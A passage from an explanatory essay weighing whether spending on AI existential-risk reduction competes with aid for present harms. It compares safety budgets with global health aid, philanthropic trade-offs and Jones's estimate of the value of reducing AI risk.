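The experiments provide much less evidence about money and policy. A participant can report being very concerned about every item on a list, but a parliamentary committee has time for only a limited number of hearings. The experiments also measured opinions shortly after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage might have a different effect. The people who decide how to spend research budgets may also respond differently from the general public. To test the claim about policy, researchers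 would have to track budgets, hearings and careers over time and check whether work on present harms lost support when work on existential risk gained it.

### What people spend

Concern about a singularity has probably not taken much money from the poor. 80,000 Hours estimated that people spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation put international aid for health in poorer countries at about $39 billion in 2025. Even if spending on AI risk had grown twentyfold since 2020, to $1 billion, it would be less than 3 per cent of that aid.

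Health aid was about $50 billion in 2024, then fell by more than $10 billion in a single year, mainly because the United States cut its contributions. Concern about superintelligence played no obvious part in the decline. Far more money goes into building AI than into making it safe. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised from investors in November 2026 is about twice a year's health aid.

Total spending on AI safety is uncertain, partly because companies do not clearly separate it from ordinary product work. Governments now pay for some of it, and Britain gave its first AI safety team £100 million in 2023. In 2025 the foundation that controls OpenAI promised $25 billion for curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI.

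For a small group of donors, AI safety does compete with helping people alive today. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, funds both AI safety and health programmes in poor countries, so money it spends on one is unavailable for the other. At $3,000 a life, the $50 million spent on AI safety in 2020 could have saved about 17,000 people through vitamin A supplements. Thorstad argues that doubts about existential risk from AI therefore strengthen the relative case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change.

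Concern for people now alive can also support spending far more. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its national income during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. American agencies typically value preventing one death at around $10 million. By that standard, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the country's annual income per head. In most versions of his model, it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of national income each year to reduce the risk from AI, even if future generations count for nothing.

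For the United States, that would be about $300 billion a year, several thousand times the 2020 estimate for the whole world. The figure rests on the assumption that spending can substantially reduce the risk. If the first few billion dollars achieved most of the reduction that research can achieve, spending the rest on research would save few lives, and people alive today would gain more if it went to hospitals.
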